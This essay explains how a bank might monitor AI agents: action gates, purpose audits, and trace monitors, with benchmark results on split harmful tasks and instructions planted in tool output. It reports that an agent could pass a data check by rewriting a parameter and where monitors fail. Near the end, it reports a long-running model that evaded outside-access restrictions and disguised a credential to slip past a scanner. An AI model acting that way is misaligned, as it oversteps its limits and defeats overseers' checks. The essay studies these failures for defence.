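A gate that checks each action before it runs can stop a harmful sequence if someone can describe the harmful end in advance and the last step passes through the gate. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's address system. The value is a server credential, and an outsider can read the record. The paper's gate checks whether the operator authorised the action and whether the outgoing data match content from a protected source. These checks don't depend on knowing who wanted the credential or why.

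Even then, the gate can block legitimate work. In tests of ordinary file processing, it denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios. The team also found that an agent could get past the data check by rewriting a parameter. Ideally, a gate would give the same result however someone divides up a task, but Zhang and colleagues call this a research objective and do not claim to have achieved it.

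Blocking the last step fails when no program can recognise the harmful outcome. If the agent steers late payers towards an expensive loan, the last step is a loan recommendation, which is part of its job. A ban on recommending that loan would also stop the agent from offering it to customers it suits.

Checking before the agent acts also fails when the last step happens elsewhere. A user can ask for several pieces of information, each harmless alone, and combine them herself. She can also split her requests between two companies' agents, so that neither company has the whole sequence.

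Some harms build up gradually, and no single step completes them. If several of the bank's agents write to the same struggling customer, the twentieth letter may be no worse than the nineteenth. The bank can keep a running total and cap the number of letters, but it has to choose the cap, and a customer may feel harassed before the total reaches it.

### Cash deposits and the crime of structuring

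US law on cash deposits contains both an exact rule and a rule about purpose. The exact rule requires a bank to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If the bank knows that several deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, so two such deposits of $6,000 require a report. A program can do this arithmetic if it has data on whose money is being deposited.

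Breaking up transactions to evade these reports is also a crime, called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally. Suppose two customers each deposit $9,500 in cash on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. One owns a restaurant that takes in about that much a day. The other sold a boat for $28,500 and split the deposits to keep the government from finding out. The reporting rule treats the two alike because no daily total exceeds $10,000, but only the boat's seller has committed a crime.

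The bank could flag repeated deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. This would catch both the seller and the restaurant owner, and it would miss anyone who deposited $4,800 at a time. If the reporting limit were lowered, people could keep their deposits below the new limit.

Evidence of purpose often comes from outside the deposit record. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a 1994 Supreme Court case, a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a debt. The casino told him it would have to report the payment. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The conversation at the casino makes his purpose fairly clear, but none of the banks would have had a record of it.

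The Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant acted to evade the reports.

The law does not expect a bank to determine whether a customer is structuring deposits, meaning splitting them to avoid reporting rules, before it accepts the cash. If the bank suspects structuring involving at least $5,000, it must file a confidential report, usually within 30 days, and investigators can then look for evidence that the bank doesn't have. The gate that checks a bank's AI agents before they act could work in the same way, letting an ambiguous action through and sending the record to someone who can investigate. This is acceptable for a deposit, which the authorities can trace later, but less acceptable for an email that gives away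 customers' data.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Privacy rules also depend on purpose. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) gives the example of a company that may use email addresses for billing but not for marketing. Vague wording makes such rules harder to apply. If the stated purpose is "communication", the company can claim that this covers both uses, even if most customers would accept only billing.

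Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) proposed a precise definition of purpose, based on the one in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011). An action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning how to achieve that purpose, so the same database query can be for reminders one day and for marketing the next.

They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well the results serve the purpose. An optimal plan has the highest expected score. To check compliance with a rule that data may be used only for reminders, an auditor asks whether the logged actions could belong to an optimal plan for sending reminders.

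Suppose the agent fetched the list of late payers, read some customers' messages about their divorces, and sent the reminders. Reading the messages did not help send the reminders, so the log does not fit the goal of sending them. The model has to exclude redundant actions explicitly, because otherwise a useless step with no penalty would leave the score unchanged and still count as part of an optimal plan.

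A log that contains only the query fits both a plan to send reminders and a plan to steer customers. If the agent then phones the people on the list with loan offers, a plan to send reminders no longer explains everything in the log. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* focuses on audits after the event because looking back often makes it possible to determine a purpose. If the agent sends every reminder and also makes a few offers that it could have made anyway, even a complete log may not show which plan it was following.

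The method also assumes that the audited agent plans rationally. Language models take detours and repeat themselves, so an agent may fail the audit merely because it worked inefficiently. The bank would also need a model of optimal behavior for the task, which is manageable for sending reminders but much harder for "help this customer with her finances".

The bank could do part of the check before the agent acts. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* describes enforcement as deciding whether a user may perform an action on certain data for a given purpose, and whether that purpose can be achieved. The bank could require its agent to declare a purpose, and then allow only the steps of the matching procedure. After declaring "reminders", the agent could fetch the list, fill in a standard letter and send it. The rule about purpose then becomes a rule about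 sequences of steps, which a gate can check exactly. This works only if the agent cannot carry the list over into its next task.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

Watching an agent for longer can rule out some goals, but several usually remain. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many different goals make the same behaviour optimal. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to maximise. In an extreme case, the goal gives every outcome a score of zero, so any behaviour is optimal because no option scores better than another.

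An observer can choose among the goals that fit an agent's actions only by adding a preference, such as one for simple goals. When an auditor concludes from a tidy log that the agent was just sending reminders, the conclusion is usually reasonable, but it rests partly on such a preference.

Even knowing the goal may not be enough to predict the next action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent whose goal is known but whose beliefs are not. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to get the best average result. It has learned exactly how well each works for its present patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which changes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far:

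| | Success with present patients | With the second drug, first set of beliefs | With the second drug, second set of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would give the new patients treatment B, and one with the second set would give them treatment A. An AI's past choices and their results don't show which set it has.

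Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out particular choices in a new setting, and that observations from several settings narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, past behaviour can't rule out any choice. These results assume an agent that always chooses what it believes is best. They identify which choices are consistent with the evidence, but don't predict which one the agent will probably make.

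For the bank, this means a year of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems if the agent is about to face a recession or a new kind of customer.

### What a trace monitor reads, and what it costs

Because a single step contains so little information, some developers use a model to evaluate the trace as it grows. Pramod and colleagues describe how such monitors can differ. A monitor may read only the latest message or everything so far, and it may score every message or only the agent's. The score may reflect how harmful the whole conversation seems or how harmful the agent's latest action is.

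A monitor can prevent an action only if it finishes before the action takes effect. A monitor that takes two seconds per action adds about 13 minutes to a task with 400 actions. That hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but a customer waiting in a chat will notice a delay before every step. The monitor can also run in the background, but if it is three actions behind, an email will be sent before the monitor checks it. The bank could let the monitor lag during reversible work and make the agent wait for it before doing anything irreversible.

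A monitor that rereads the whole trace after every message processes many more tokens (words or parts of words) than one that reads each message once. For a trace of N messages of 200 tokens each, reading each message once takes 200N tokens, while rereading the trace after every message takes 200 × N(N + 1)/2. For 30 messages that is 6,000 tokens compared with 93,000, and for 300 messages it is 60,000 compared with about 9 million. Pramod and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to score every message.

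The monitor is also limited to traces from agents the bank controls. If one agent gives each part of a split task to a different helper, a monitor that reads only one helper's trace gets little more information than one that reads single messages. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that hands out the work, since its trace contains every request. That doesn't help if a customer divides the task among several companies' agents.

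### Results on split tasks

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) built an earlier set of split tasks and tested what they call sequential monitors, which estimate the probability that the overall goal is harmful. The monitors read the user's requests and the tool outputs as they accumulate, but not the agent's replies. Pramod and colleagues report that Chen's team found harmful requests harder to recognise when unrelated harmless ones come between them, and that cheap models still make strong sequential monitors.

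Pramod and colleagues turned these tasks into full traces by having an agent carry out the requests with simulated tools. They also included traces in which the harmful instruction comes from text planted in a tool's output. The table gives the share of harmful traces flagged by four monitors, all built on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. For each figure, the team chose the best threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless traces.

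| Monitor | Split task, flagged at all | Split task, first flag in window | Planted text, flagged at all | Planted text, first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and rates the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything, rates the overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| Reads everything, rates the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
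| Extracts suspicious quotations, then rates those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole trace helps detect split tasks, as the argument about prefixes suggests. But the monitor that rates overall intent is useless against planted instructions. This benchmark's harmless traces also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that reacts to their presence flags both harmless and harmful traces.

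The monitors from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had the same weakness. Pramod and colleagues tried nine versions of the monitors' instructions. On split tasks, five versions had a usable threshold. Those five flagged 93% to 95% of the harmful traces, but only 6% to 26% inside the window. On planted text, all nine versions did little or no better than chance at telling harmful traces from harmless ones.

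Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many of these were not mistakes. The team examined 21 flags that came well before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email, which the labelling rules do not count as harmful until the agent sends it. Two were on steps that were already harmful but had been labelled too late, and one had no basis. A bank might well want a warning at the drafting stage. But a company's real IT department also drafts emails to its staff, so different goals are most likely to produce the same prefix during these preparatory steps.

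The team also illustrated the identical-prefix argument directly by copying harmful traces up to a chosen message and then having the agent refuse to continue. The monitors' scores on the shared part are necessarily the same in both versions. In copies where the agent refused at what had been the first harmful step, the monitors that rate the agent's actions had already flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most of the underlying models. These are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect harmful actions by the agent, but not if it is meant to detect a user's harmful aim. The monitor that rates overall intent usually gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because the refusal mentions the suspected harm.

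The figures in the table are too optimistic for a bank, which has to fix its threshold in advance. When the team set thresholds on a separate group of harmless traces, the share flagged inside the window fell from 43% to 21% for the monitor that rates the latest action, and from 50% to 38% for the one that extracts quotations. A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high, because a bank with 10,000 tasks a day would interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones. When false alarms were limited to 2%, most of the main monitors had no usable threshold.

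One model wrote all the agent's messages and tool outputs and had access to the harmful goal while doing so, so real traces may be harder to judge. The benchmark also doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to avoid the monitor.

### Harm that nobody intended

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines agent traces with no attacker, a harmless request and working tools. In one example, an agent rescheduling a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. The benchmark has 596 traces, averaging 24 steps each. Most are synthetic, and 60 are reconstructions based on audits of office agents.

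Some of these failures break rules that a gate can check exactly. An agent that transfers money without confirming the account lacks a valid approval, and one that reports a hotel price of $90 after the booking system returned $120 contradicts a recorded fact. Other cases require judgement about, for example, whether a request to "sort out" a trip includes permission to book it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at judging complete traces, reached 84.5% accuracy on 536 synthetic traces, compared with 93.1% for trained people. Always answering "risky" would be correct for about three quarters of these traces. Finding the faulty step was harder. Sonnet scored 59 out of 100 and people scored 90, on a measure that counts both missed steps and false alarms and accepts answers within three steps of the right one. When Sonnet also had to name the general type of failure, its score fell to 46.

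To approximate live monitoring, Wang and colleagues cut each risky trace off just after its first risky action and mixed these with 400 harmless beginnings. The counts below follow from their published scores for Sonnet:

| | Risky traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Cut after the first risky action | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |

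The drop from 88% to 40% is partly because the model flagged less overall, which also reduced its false alarms. But it got worse at telling the two kinds apart too, presumably because later steps often show that an earlier one was wrong. No other model in the test did noticeably better on the shortened traces, though stronger models released since then may.

Even in its 161 successes, the monitor would act too late to prevent the first risky action, because the shortened trace already includes it. If that action sent the private notes, the monitor can only stop later actions.

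### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company added a trace monitor after checks on single actions had failed. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to an internal chat, but it also followed a benchmark's public instructions to submit them to an outside website. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. In another case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

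In both cases the model pursued its assigned task by means nobody had approved. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough to track the intent behind a whole sequence of actions, and paused access to the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole trace for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and resume the work if the alarm was false.

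This arrangement suits an agent that oversteps what its user wanted. It would do little to stop a user who splits a harmful task into innocent steps, because that same user decides whether to continue. A bank would have to send alarms about customers' requests to its own staff rather than to the customers.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and the reruns did not always reproduce the misbehaviour.

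One missed action was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran. Calling this "low severity" may be fair for a research machine, but a bank should rate the same command by what it would have done.

OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It also says it made the first version conservative and has been adjusting it since to interrupt people less often.
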